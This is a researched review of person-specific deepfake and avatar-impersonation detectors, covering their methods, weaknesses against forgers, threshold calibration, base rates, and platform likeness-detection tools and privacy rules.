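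The system's automatic measure of imitation is less strict than a word-based detector. It counts how often the mouth is open, wide or pursed to various degrees, regardless of order. Suppose a speaker opens their mouth by 4, 8 and 12 millimetres on three words, and an imitation opens it by 12, 4 and 8 millimetres. The two would be identical by this measure, although the imitation's mouth opening is wrong on every word.

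Commercial generators are designed to copy more than lip movements. HeyGen's research team says in *Avatar V* (2026) that its avatars should be "behaviorally recognizable", with the person's talking rhythm, small expressions and gestures. Earlier systems typically work from a single picture, but Avatar V uses the whole reference video each time it generates a new video. Its training links clips of the same person in different scenes so that the model learns to separate the person from the setting. POI-Forensics compares segments from different videos for the same reason.

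HeyGen says its Avatar V software learns a user's mannerisms from a 15-second clip. A clip that short shows only one mood and one setting, and HeyGen advises users to be more expressive than feels natural, so the avatar may copy a performance instead of ordinary habits. But Avatar V can also use several minutes of video. Although HeyGen forbids avatars of people without their consent, a forger with similar software could use the same public footage of a politician that the detector uses.

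HeyGen says its earlier avatars "recycled the same gestures". A viewer might find this repetition suspicious, but POI-Forensics and MOTIF probably would not flag it, because they compare a video with its closest match in the reference set. If the repeated gestures come from a video that is also in the reference set, the match could be very close.

HeyGen also tested Avatar 6 by showing people a real recording beside an avatar speaking the same sentence. Viewers picked the avatar as the real one in 42.2% of 270 answers, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. For Avatar V, the figure was about 22%. These are the vendor's own results, and viewers judged which video was real, not whether the avatar moved like the person. Lu and colleagues and *Talk Like You* don't report how person-specific detectors score their videos either.

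### Could a detector help a forger?

A model that can score someone's mannerisms could probably help produce them. This is an inference from how the systems work, and their developers have not demonstrated it with a detector.

Methods for detecting deepfakes could also help generators imitate a specific person's expressions. The most direct reason to think so is that ExposeAnyone, a detector, is itself a generator of facial expressions adapted to one person. It could generate that person's expressions for a new speech, and other software could turn them into pictures. MirrorTalk, a video generator, provides some experimental support. Part of its training teaches it to tell speakers apart, much as a detector's training does. When Lu and colleagues removed this part, its style similarity fell from 0.938 to 0.901.

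A forger could also make many versions of a fake and keep the one that a detector rates as most genuine. If each version had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 would pass would be about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

Withholding the trained model, as Boháček and Farid did, offers less protection for a detector that enrols people from sample videos. Cozzolino and colleagues published the code for POI-Forensics, so anyone with about ten videos of a politician can enrol that politician and test fakes against the detector. A fake that passes one detector may still fail another that measures something else.

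### Skilled impersonators

A forger can hire a performer to imitate someone's mannerisms instead of copying them with software. The evidence on this is old and limited. The 2019 detector distinguished Obama from his impersonators with few errors, but the comedian who imitated Nicolas Cage made a deepfake harder for ID-Reveal to tell from genuine footage. Comedians also tend to exaggerate habits an audience will recognise, whereas someone trying to pass a detector would aim for accuracy.

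Better generators should help performers avoid detection only if they imitate the victim well. Libourel and Dugelay noted that reenactments often stay close to the expression in the victim's portrait, which hides some of the performer's own movements. A generator that transferred every movement accurately would make a stranger's mannerisms easier to detect, but it would also preserve the details of a good imitation.

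### Edits of a few words

A forger may need to change only a few words, such as "will" to "will not". Short edits are hard to detect because most of the video is genuine. POI-Forensics averages its results over three-second segments, and a one-minute video has 20 of them. If one altered segment scores four standard deviations lower than it should, the average falls by only 0.2 standard deviations.

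Judging every segment separately avoids this problem but creates false alarms. If each segment has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, a genuine one-minute video with 20 segments has an 88% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). To reduce this to about 10%, the user would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per segment.

At that threshold, the detector would miss nearly all short reenactments. Its AUC for a single segment of a reenactment is only about 70%. If the scores of genuine and altered segments follow bell curves of equal width, that AUC puts their averages about 0.74 standard deviations apart, and the detector would catch about 3% of altered segments.

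A user who knows which words are in dispute can check that passage alone. A false alarm rate of 10% per segment may be acceptable when checking only one segment, but by the same calculation the detector would still catch only about 30% of altered segments. The lip-closure test doesn't help much either, since three seconds of speech contain only about two M, B or P sounds. The original recording would probably provide much better evidence, if it can be found.

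### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can make small changes to a video that are designed to mislead a detector but that viewers hardly notice. Boháček and Farid describe person-specific methods as resilient to such attacks. Cozzolino and colleagues got less reassuring results with Korean fakes that KoDF's creators had altered to mislead an artifact-based network. The table gives these results. POI-Forensics used only the picture because the attack did not affect the sound.

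| Detector | AUC | Fakes caught at a 10% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| POI-Forensics | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| ICT-Ref, which also uses a reference set | 78.0% | 48.2% |
| ID-Reveal | 73.4% | 27.6% |
| Winner of Facebook's challenge | 61.5% | 23.7% |
| RealForensics | 55.5% | 3.7% |
| LipForensics | 54.8% | 16.2% |

The three detectors with a reference set did best, but even POI-Forensics missed half of the fakes. The attack was designed against a different detector, so these results show only how well it transfers to others. An attack designed against POI-Forensics would probably make it miss more. ID-Reveal uses only face-model coefficients and did worse than POI-Forensics, so relying on movement and face shape instead of pixels is not a complete defence.

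Random noise can also weaken detection. In a separate test that included sound, strong noise in the picture lowered POI-Forensics's AUC from 89.9% to 78.8%, and noise in both picture and sound lowered it to 74.2%. Viewers would notice noise this strong, but they might attribute it to a bad recording.

### Is it harder to imitate everything at once?

Cozzolino and colleagues assume that any manipulation, however accurate, will disturb some of the features that identify a person. A forger therefore has to reproduce all of these features, because a single error may be enough for a detector to catch the fake. The Zelenskyy detector caught few lip-sync clips from the face or the arms alone, but nearly all of them from both together. When the voice is included, the detector checks 780 relations between measurements.

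Some current generators are far from imitating all of a person's facial expressions and speaking movements. *Talk Like You* mainly models the mouth and leaves personal eye and head movements to future work. It can also become unstable when someone opens their mouth unusually wide. A forger could add head movements from another system, but these might not match the lip movements.

However, Avatar V works from whole videos, in which the face, head and hands already move together, so it could learn many of the 780 relations at once without anyone specifying them. An imitation also only has to fall within the person's normal range of variation.

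The argument's strength therefore depends on whether a generator can learn one person's combinations of movements from the available footage. Researchers could test this by enrolling people with one set of genuine videos, giving a generator such as Avatar V a different set, and comparing the fakes with new genuine videos from the same settings. Varying the generator's footage from 15 seconds to several minutes would show whether people with a lot of public video are easier to imitate.

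## Can movement show who is driving a synthetic face?

People can now appear in calls and recordings through avatars, which are synthetic versions of themselves that copy their movements. An honest user's video is therefore synthetic too, so looking for traces of synthesis won't expose an impostor. A detector has to check whose movements animate the face. *Is It Really You?* (Pedrouzo-Rodriguez, Delgado-DeRobles and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the risk with an early 2024 fraud in which criminals used AI-generated video of a company executive to trick an employee into transferring about $25 million.

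*Avatar Fingerprinting for Authorized Use of Synthetic Talking-Head Videos* (Prashnani, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) named this task avatar fingerprinting. The driver is the person whose movements animate the avatar. A video of Anna's avatar is a self-reenactment if Anna drives it and a cross-reenactment if Ben does. A detector should accept the first and flag the second, even though the same software may have made both.

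This tests who is driving the face, not whether the video is authorised. If Anna hired Ben to perform as her, the detector would still flag the video. It would probably accept a video in which a thief animated Anna's avatar with an old recording of her. Using an old recording is harder in a live call, where the movements have to fit the conversation.

Some devices can check directly who is driving a synthetic face. *Universal Facial Encoding of Codec Avatars from VR Headsets* (2024) warns that anyone with physical access to a headset could drive its owner's avatar, and suggests biometrically matching the wearer to the avatar. Someone who receives only the finished video has to rely on the movements in it.

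### Grouping videos by driver

To learn to ignore appearance, a network needs examples of many people driving the same face. Prashnani and colleagues built a dataset of such examples, called NVFAIR. They recorded 46 people in pairs on video calls, where each person answered seven questions freely and recited thirty short passages. They added 115 actors from two existing collections, CREMA-D and RAVDESS. They then used three generators to animate a picture of each of the 161 people with everyone's movements, including that person's own, which produced 654,726 synthetic videos.

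The detector finds 126 landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth, in every frame and measures the distance between each pair. That gives 126 × 125 / 2 = 7,875 distances per frame, or about 559,000 for a clip of 71 frames. A network turns these into an embedding. The distances still depend on the shape of the face, so the training has to discourage the network from using it. The loss for a clip is

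L = −log [ N / (N + Q + R) ]

Each letter is a sum of similarities between the clip and other videos:

- N covers videos with the same driver, whatever face they show.
- Q covers videos that show the same face but have a different driver.
- R covers the driver's own clips with their frames in random order.

The similarity of two clips is e^(−d²), where d is the distance between their embeddings, and only the closest clip in each video counts. As in POI-Forensics, the loss falls as the same person's share of the total similarity rises. Recognising the face would not raise that share enough, because every video in Q shows the same face as the clip. Recognising a characteristic smile in a single frame would not be enough either, because the shuffled clips in R contain the same smile.

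The researchers tested the detector on 35 people it had not trained on. The table gives the AUC for telling cross-reenactments from self-reenactments of the same person and includes two detectors designed for ordinary deepfakes.

| Detector | Face-vid2vid | TPS | LIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar fingerprinting | 87% | 85% | 84% |
| 2019 correlations | 73% | 68% | 67% |
| ID-Reveal | 72% | 71% | 67% |

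Most of the improvement came from the new loss. With ID-Reveal's loss, replacing the coefficients of a 3D morphable model with landmark distances raised the AUC only from 71.8% to 75.4%. The new loss raised it to 86.8%, and the shuffled clips accounted for 1.8 points of that gain. Prashnani and colleagues noticed that the morphable model smoothed out subtle movements. This smoothing could also limit the deepfake detectors that use such a model.

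When they trained the network on one generator and tested it on the other two, the average AUC was still 83%.

### Subtracting each frame from the next

Landmarks do not record how the cheeks or the skin around the eyes move. The 2026 network by Chapariniya and colleagues, which identified drivers far better from changes between frames than from a still picture, works on the video frames themselves. It computes a set of features for each frame and subtracts them from those of the next. If the features f at time t are the sum of a fixed appearance a and a movement m, the appearance cancels out:

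f(t+1) − f(t) = [a + m(t+1)] − [a + m(t)] = m(t+1) − m(t)

Suppose one feature has the values 11, 13 and 12 in three frames of Anna's face. With the same driver, it might be 51, 53 and 52 on Ben's face. From one frame to the next, the value changes by 2 and then −1 on both faces. Real features do not separate so neatly into appearance and movement, but removing the subtraction lowered the AUC from 87.7% to 64.9%, even though the network then received both appearance and movement.

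Longer clips helped too. The AUC rose from 81.3% with 16 frames to 89.1% with 128, or about five seconds.

The method also seemed to work on generators that weren't used in training. After training on one of NVFAIR's three generators, it scored between 83.3% and 87.2% on the other two. But all three predate the diffusion models used for some newer avatars, so this was a limited test.

### Newer and unfamiliar generators

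Pedrouzo-Rodriguez, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Avatar Fingerprinting*, built a dataset called AVAPrintDB with three more recent generators. GAGAvatar builds a three-dimensional head from a single picture, LivePortrait warps the picture, and HunyuanPortrait uses a diffusion model. They ran the same recordings of 109 people through all three generators, which produced 66,069 videos. Any difference in results between generators therefore comes from the software, not from what the drivers did.

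They found that avatars still carry information about their drivers, but that the detectors were highly sensitive to changes in the generator or source recordings. The recordings are also narrow, since they come from CREMA-D and RAVDESS, where actors speak set sentences with prescribed emotions for only two to four seconds.

The training data for the 2026 competition Who is Behind the Avatar contain 201 drivers, and the two videos in a test pair may show different faces. In *Unveil the Mask*, Ogata, Yoshiyama and colleagues (2026) report the AUC of their entry and of two baselines, including the frame-difference method.

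| Detector | Generators used in training | Unseen generators |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark baseline | 80.4% | 52.9% |
| Frame differences | 84.4% | 52.0% |
| Ogata and colleagues | 90.1% | 63.7% |

Both baselines were close to guessing on unseen generators, so the good results across generators on NVFAIR may mean only that its three generators alter movement in similar ways. The competition may also be harder because the detector may have had to match one generator's version of a person's movements with another's. Ogata and colleagues describe the unseen-generator pairs as coming from different generators.

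Ogata and colleagues suspect that the method relies partly on cues specific to the generators it trained on. The avatar's appearance does not seem to be the problem. They trained a simple classifier to identify an avatar's face from the frame-difference embeddings, and it was right 2.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% for guessing.

For unseen generators, they therefore used only landmarks. They also randomly distorted the training movements to imitate what an unknown generator might do, for example by smoothing them, stretching them in time or delaying one part of the face. In one comparison, the distortions raised the AUC on unseen generators from 61.1% to 62.7% but lowered it on known ones from 77.8% to 72.8%.

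A detector with an AUC of 63.7% would be of little use in a call. If the scores of owners and impostors follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 22% of impostors when set to wrongly flag 10% of owners. A detector with an AUC of 90.1% would catch about 70% at the same setting.

The competition also compared people speaking with people listening, which matters because people on a call are silent much of the time. On known generators, Ogata and colleagues' entry scored 94.6% when both videos showed speech and 92.8% when both showed listening. When one showed speech and the other listening, it scored 84.5% or 88.1%, depending on which was the reference, so a reference set for calls should include both speech and listening.

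### Catching an impostor from the call's own data

Some experimental video-call systems save bandwidth by sending one portrait at the start of the call and then, for each frame, only a short code for head pose and expression. The receiver's software generates the video from the portrait and the codes. An impostor can send someone else's portrait and drive it live with their own expressions and head movements, which researchers call puppeteering.

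Vahdati, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking Puppeteers*, use the codes to detect whether the sender is the person in the portrait, without examining the generated video. The codes are meant to describe only pose and expression, but they also contain traces of the sender's anatomy, such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the jaw. The receiver can also compute a code from the portrait and check whether its traces match the sender's.

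A direct comparison works poorly, because pose and expression affect the codes much more than anatomy does. Two people looking in the same direction can have more similar codes than one person smiling and not smiling. Vahdati and colleagues therefore train two small networks to bring out the anatomy, one for the live codes and one for the portrait's. Their loss is

L = (1 − similarity to the sender's own portrait) + λ × average similarity to other people's portraits in the same pose

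The number λ sets how much weight the second part gets. The other people's portraits have the same pose as the sender, so the networks have to tell people apart by anatomy. A third network then combines the scores of about 40 frames, or 1.3 seconds, into a decision.

The average AUC over five generators and the three collections in NVFAIR was about 97%. None of the seven ordinary deepfake detectors tested reached 70% on any combination of generator and collection. When Vahdati and colleagues trained only on the 46 people from the video calls and tested on the actors, the AUC was 92.5%. The people and recordings in this test were new, but the generators were the same. The lack of new generators matters less here than it would for a video found online, because the system used for the call is known and the makers of the receiver's software can train the detector for it.

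The method needs no enrolment, because the portrait sent at the start of the call serves as the reference. It is less reliable when the camera cannot see the face clearly because of large head turns, poor lighting, motion blur, or hands or objects in front of the face. It recognises the driver's anatomy rather than their mannerisms, so its results are not evidence that movement alone would be enough to identify someone. An impostor who controls the sending software might be able to alter the codes to hide their anatomy.

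### Movements that never reach the avatar

An avatar can reveal its driver's mannerisms only if the generator reproduces them. In one of NVFAIR's examples, the driver squints but the avatar's eyes are shut, even when the avatar shows the driver's own face. In *Is It Really You?*, Pedrouzo-Rodriguez and colleagues show a GAGAvatar face that frowns less than its driver and does not follow the driver's mouth movements precisely. Prashnani and colleagues found that people who show little expression are also harder to identify.

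It is unclear how much this reduces accuracy. The landmark detector in *Is It Really You?*, trained on avatars from both collections of actors, had an AUC of 83.3% on CREMA-D avatars and 74.7% on RAVDESS avatars. It did about equally well on the original videos, which no generator had smoothed. Perhaps the landmarks were too coarse to capture the lost details anyway.

### Avatars without a human driver

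Many avatars take their movements from a sound recording or a typed script. *Leveraging Avatar Fingerprinting* treats audio-driven animation as a separate problem, since no one's face supplies the movements. If Anna and a thief both type the same sentence into her avatar software, the two videos could be identical, and no one could tell from the movements who typed it. Preventing misuse then requires controlling who can use the avatar, as Google does with its Vids avatars.

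A cloned voice can have a human driver, however, because some software converts one person's speech into another person's voice but keeps the words and the manner of speaking. For *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting*, Gerstner (2026) converted recordings of NVFAIR's 46 video-call participants into one another's voices, which produced about 90 hours of speech, and made nearly five hours in which people drove their own cloned voices. TitaNet, an existing speaker recognition network, separated real from cloned speech with an AUC of 98%, but its embeddings depended more on how the voice sounded than on who was driving it. Gerstner reports promising early results from retraining it to group recordings by driver.

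### Enrolling every user

Avatar fingerprinting also requires reference clips for everyone it protects. These can be avatar videos, as long as the right person drove them. But someone joining a call with strangers will usually have no clips for the others. An organisation could collect clips from its staff when it issues their avatars. Given the results on unseen generators, it might have to retrain the detector and collect new clips whenever it changed its avatar software.

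## How is a score turned into a verdict?

Turning a detector's score into a verdict means deciding how poor a match must be before calling a video fake. The raw score is little help, because one person's genuine videos may have a typical similarity of −40 and another's −55.

### A threshold for each person

POI-Forensics therefore measures each similarity in standard deviations from the mean for the person's genuine videos. Cozzolino and colleagues assume that the resulting scores of genuine videos follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), which gives the threshold for any false alarm rate. The last column applies this to the earlier example of a politician with a mean of −40 and a standard deviation of 5.

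| Chosen false alarm rate | Threshold in standard deviations | Threshold as a similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | −46.4 |
| 1% | −2.33 | −51.6 |
| 0.1% | −3.09 | −55.5 |

A segment with a similarity of −48 is 1.6 standard deviations below the mean. The detector would flag it at the 10% setting, which Cozzolino and colleagues use in their experiments, but not at the 1% setting.

### Is the bell curve a safe assumption?

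The reference set contains about 100 segments, so Cozzolino and colleagues consider their estimates of the mean and standard deviation reliable. But the segments come from as few as ten videos, and segments from the same video tend to be alike, so in the worst case they provide little more information than ten independent measurements.

With only ten measurements, strict thresholds are much less strict than they appear. Even if genuine scores follow a perfect bell curve, errors in the estimated mean and standard deviation raise an intended false alarm rate of 10% to about 13% on average, 1% to about 2.7%, and 0.1% to about 0.8%.

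The scores may not follow a bell curve either, because each is the best of many comparisons, and such maximums tend to have a lopsided distribution. POI-Forensics also keeps the lowest of its three scores, which are for the face, the voice and the two together. If these were independent and each had a 10% chance of falling below the threshold, at least one would fall below it 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). They are related, so the true figure for a segment is probably between 10% and 27%.

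Averaging scores over a whole video has the opposite effect, because it smooths out scores that are low by chance. Cozzolino and colleagues acknowledge that a video's segments are not independent, which makes it hard to calculate how much averaging helps.

A user can check the threshold by running the detector on genuine videos that are not in the reference set. These should be about as long as the questioned video, especially with MOTIF. It scores a video by its best-matching window, so a longer video has more chances to match. The check needs a lot of footage, because a detector that flags none of 30 genuine videos could still have a false alarm rate of almost 10%.

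Shiohara and colleagues also assume that scores follow a bell curve for ExposeAnyone, where a higher score means a more suspicious video. They calculate the mean and standard deviation from eight genuine videos of each person and set the threshold one, two or three standard deviations above the mean. The table shows each threshold's accuracy on KoDF and the false alarm rates that the bell curve implies, both when the mean and standard deviation are known exactly and when they are estimated from eight videos.

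| Threshold | False alarms, exact values | False alarms, estimated from eight videos | Accuracy on KoDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | about 19% | 89.7% |
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | about 5% | 90.9% |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 0.1% | about 1.3% | 86.4% |

Shiohara and colleagues take the similar accuracies as a sign that the method separates genuine videos from fakes well. But accuracy combines false alarms and missed fakes, which matter differently to a user. Half the test videos were fake, so if the strictest threshold really flagged about 1% of genuine videos, it must have missed about a quarter of the fakes. A threshold set on footage as uniform as KoDF's could also be too strict for someone filmed in varied settings.

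### Why a high AUC can mislead

An AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. The 2019 results by Agarwal and colleagues show how much it can hide about a detector's performance at practical thresholds. The table gives the share of genuine ten-second clips that the detector accepted when the threshold was set to let through 1%, 5% or 10% of the fakes or impersonations.

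| Comparison | AUC | 1% let through | 5% let through | 10% let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama and reenactments | 97% | 40% | 85% | 96% |
| Obama and face swaps | 95% | 61% | 81% | 87% |
| Clinton and impersonators | 93% | 22% | 55% | 76% |
| Warren and impersonators | 100% | 97% | 98% | 99% |

The 1% here is the share of fakes that pass as genuine, not the false alarm rate. To reject 99% of reenactment clips, the detector also had to reject 60% of Obama's genuine clips, despite an AUC of 97%. At the same 1% rate, it rejected fewer genuine clips when tested against face swaps, although its AUC for them was lower.

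A few convincing fakes can cause this. Suppose a test has 100 genuine videos and 100 fakes. The detector ranks two of the fakes as more genuine than the same 60 genuine videos, and ranks the other 98 below every genuine video. Only 120 of the 10,000 pairs of one genuine video and one fake are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 98.8%. But a threshold that lets through no more than one fake must also reject those 60 genuine videos.

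A detector can rank videos well and still classify them badly if its threshold is in the wrong place. In the comparison by Cozzolino and colleagues, LipForensics had an AUC of 92.9% on KoDF but an accuracy of only 56.1% at a fixed threshold. POI-Forensics had an AUC of 98.2% on compressed DF-TIMIT videos but an accuracy of 76.3%. Cozzolino and colleagues conclude that each detector needs calibration before it can work in realistic conditions.

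Affatato and colleagues report a more flattering measure for MOTIF, balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of genuine videos accepted and the share of fakes caught. They calculate it for each person at whichever threshold gives the best result on the test videos, reasoning that a user would have some samples of the person to calibrate the detector. But a real user would have to choose the threshold before knowing which questioned videos are fake.

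When there are few videos per person, choosing the threshold after scoring them inflates accuracy. A detector that ranks two genuine videos and two fakes at random has an average balanced accuracy of 71% at the best threshold. This may explain why POI-Forensics, run without sound, has a balanced accuracy of 59.9% on DeepSpeak's lip-sync fakes although its AUC there is 43.4%, worse than guessing. MOTIF's balanced accuracy of 75.5% on FakeAVCeleb's lip-sync fakes, where its AUC is 63.7%, is probably too high for the same reason.

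### How many flagged videos are fake?

How a score is turned into a verdict depends on how common fakes are among the videos checked (the base rate). Suppose a fact-checking team runs a detector on 1,000 videos, 50 of which are fake. At a lenient threshold, the detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine videos. It therefore flags 45 fakes and 95 genuine videos, so only 32% of the flagged videos are fake.

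At a stricter threshold, the detector catches 60% of fakes and has a false alarm rate of 1%. It now flags 30 fakes and about 10 genuine videos, so about 76% of flagged videos are fake. However, it misses 20 fakes instead of five.

In general, if p is the share of fakes among all the videos, d the share of fakes caught and f the false alarm rate, then

share of flagged videos that are fake = d × p / [d × p + f × (1 − p)]

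The table applies this formula to the same two thresholds.

| Fakes among the videos checked | Flagged videos that are fake, lenient threshold | Flagged videos that are fake, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| 1 in 20 | 32% | 76% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 98% |

A platform that screens every upload may be closer to the first row, and a newsroom that checks only videos it already doubts may be closer to the last. The same flag is therefore much stronger evidence in the newsroom.

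The base rate also matters when a user interprets a single score. The probability that a low-scoring segment is fake depends on how common fakes are, how often fakes score that low, and how often genuine video does. Under the bell curve, only about three in 100,000 genuine segments score at least four standard deviations below the mean, but this does not make a segment with such a score 99.997% likely to be fake.

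### What a mismatch proves

A mismatch shows that the person in the video did not look, move or sound as they do in the reference set. A deepfake can cause this, but so can a human impersonator, an unusual setting, an illness, a beauty filter or a face-tracking error. A match does not prove that a video is genuine, because a video with a short edit or a good imitation can still match the reference set.

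After a mismatch, a user can first check whether the software tracked the face correctly, then repeat the test with reference videos from a setting more like that of the questioned video. The user can also test other genuine videos of the person from that setting. If the detector flags those too, the mismatch is weak evidence that the questioned video is fake.

The next step is to find out where the video came from. Useful evidence includes the earliest upload, the full recording the clip may have come from, and footage of the same event from another camera. The person shown can say whether they made the statement, though people sometimes have reasons to disown a real recording. An artifact-based detector can provide separate evidence.

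Celine Samson, who heads online verification at the Philippine fact-checking organisation VERA Files, has told her team never to base a fact-check on just one tool (VERA Files, 2025). According to the human rights organisation WITNESS (2025), detection tools are very accurate when someone speaks directly to the camera with clear sound and no background noise, but such videos are the exception. Most of the manipulated media it describes is harder to analyse because of poor quality, several layers of editing or the variety of languages.

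### Who uses these detectors?

Fact-checkers have had some access to person-specific detection through vera.ai, a mainly EU-funded project that developed tools against disinformation. The project's fact sheet *POI-Forensics* lists the detector of that name as one of the project's components. *And that's a wrap!* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union, reports that many of the project's tools are now part of the Verification Plugin, a free browser extension, or of Truly Media, a platform where fact-checkers work together. The deepfake video detector listed for that platform in Tsabouraki's *vera.ai results integrated in Truly Media* (2025) came from a different partner, the Greek research institute CERTH-ITI. These documents don't show whether anyone used POI-Forensics on a real case.

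Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders can also ask forensic experts for help through the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which WITNESS leads (Tech Policy Press, *Five things 2025 taught us about AI deception and detection*).

YouTube enrols people on a much larger scale for its likeness detection tool, which searches new uploads for an enrolled person's face. YouTube opened it to members of its Partner Program in October 2025 and to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists in March 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). In May 2026 it opened to all creators aged 18 and over, though not in every country. YouTube added voice matching in September, according to *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026). TikTok was testing a similar tool by July (Priyadarshini, 2026, *After YouTube, TikTok is testing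 its own AI likeness detection tool*).

To enrol, a person submits a government-issued ID and a short selfie video. YouTube makes a template of their face from the selfie video and images from their own uploads. It scans each new upload once and lists possible matches for the person to review. The person can request removal, make a copyright complaint or leave the video online.

A match on YouTube means that a face in the video looks like the enrolled person's and the video is worth reviewing, whereas a match in a person-specific detector is evidence that the video is genuine. YouTube warns that its list of matches may include real footage, such as clips of a creator's videos that other channels have uploaded. Its description of the tool mentions matching faces but not comparing mannerisms.

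Face matching could find videos that appear to show a person, and a person-specific detector could then help separate the real clips from the fakes. YouTube already hosts many genuine videos of its creators, which could serve as reference sets.

At first, YouTube's tool only led to requests. The company stressed in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* that "detection does not guarantee removal", partly because it wants to protect parody and satire. Since August 2026, however, a match can also become a claim that blocks a video completely. Rijo lists four grounds on which the uploader can dispute a claim:

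- the person gave explicit consent
- the video is parody, satire or in the public interest
- the content is not altered or made with AI
- the claimed content does not appear in the video

The third ground matters most for false alarms, because someone who uploaded real footage can use it to challenge the claim. Labelling a video as AI-generated is not a defence, because the uploader still needs permission to use the person's likeness.

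### Consent and privacy

A detector that can recognise a person's mannerisms could also identify that person in other videos, and people can't change their mannerisms the way they can change a stolen password. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, data on behavioural characteristics counts as biometric data if technical processing of those characteristics allows someone to be uniquely identified. The regulation generally prohibits using biometric data for that purpose, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

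YouTube relies on consent to process the data of people who enrol. It keeps their templates for up to three years after they last signed in, and deletes them if they turn the feature off. It needs separate permission to use the templates to improve its detection models.

YouTube has to scan every face in new uploads, including children's, to find the people who have enrolled. It cites "legitimate interests" rather than consent as its justification, and says it discards the scans immediately and cannot use them to identify anyone who has not enrolled.

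Researchers and newsrooms can build a reference set without the person's involvement, as the 2019 study did with YouTube videos of politicians. If a newsroom had to ask for consent, a politician it was investigating could refuse to keep a damaging video from being authenticated. The case for proceeding without consent is weaker for private individuals, who have less public footage and whose speech is less often a matter of public interest. In either case, a newsroom can limit the risk by using the stored embeddings only to check videos said to show that person and deleting them when it no longer needs them.
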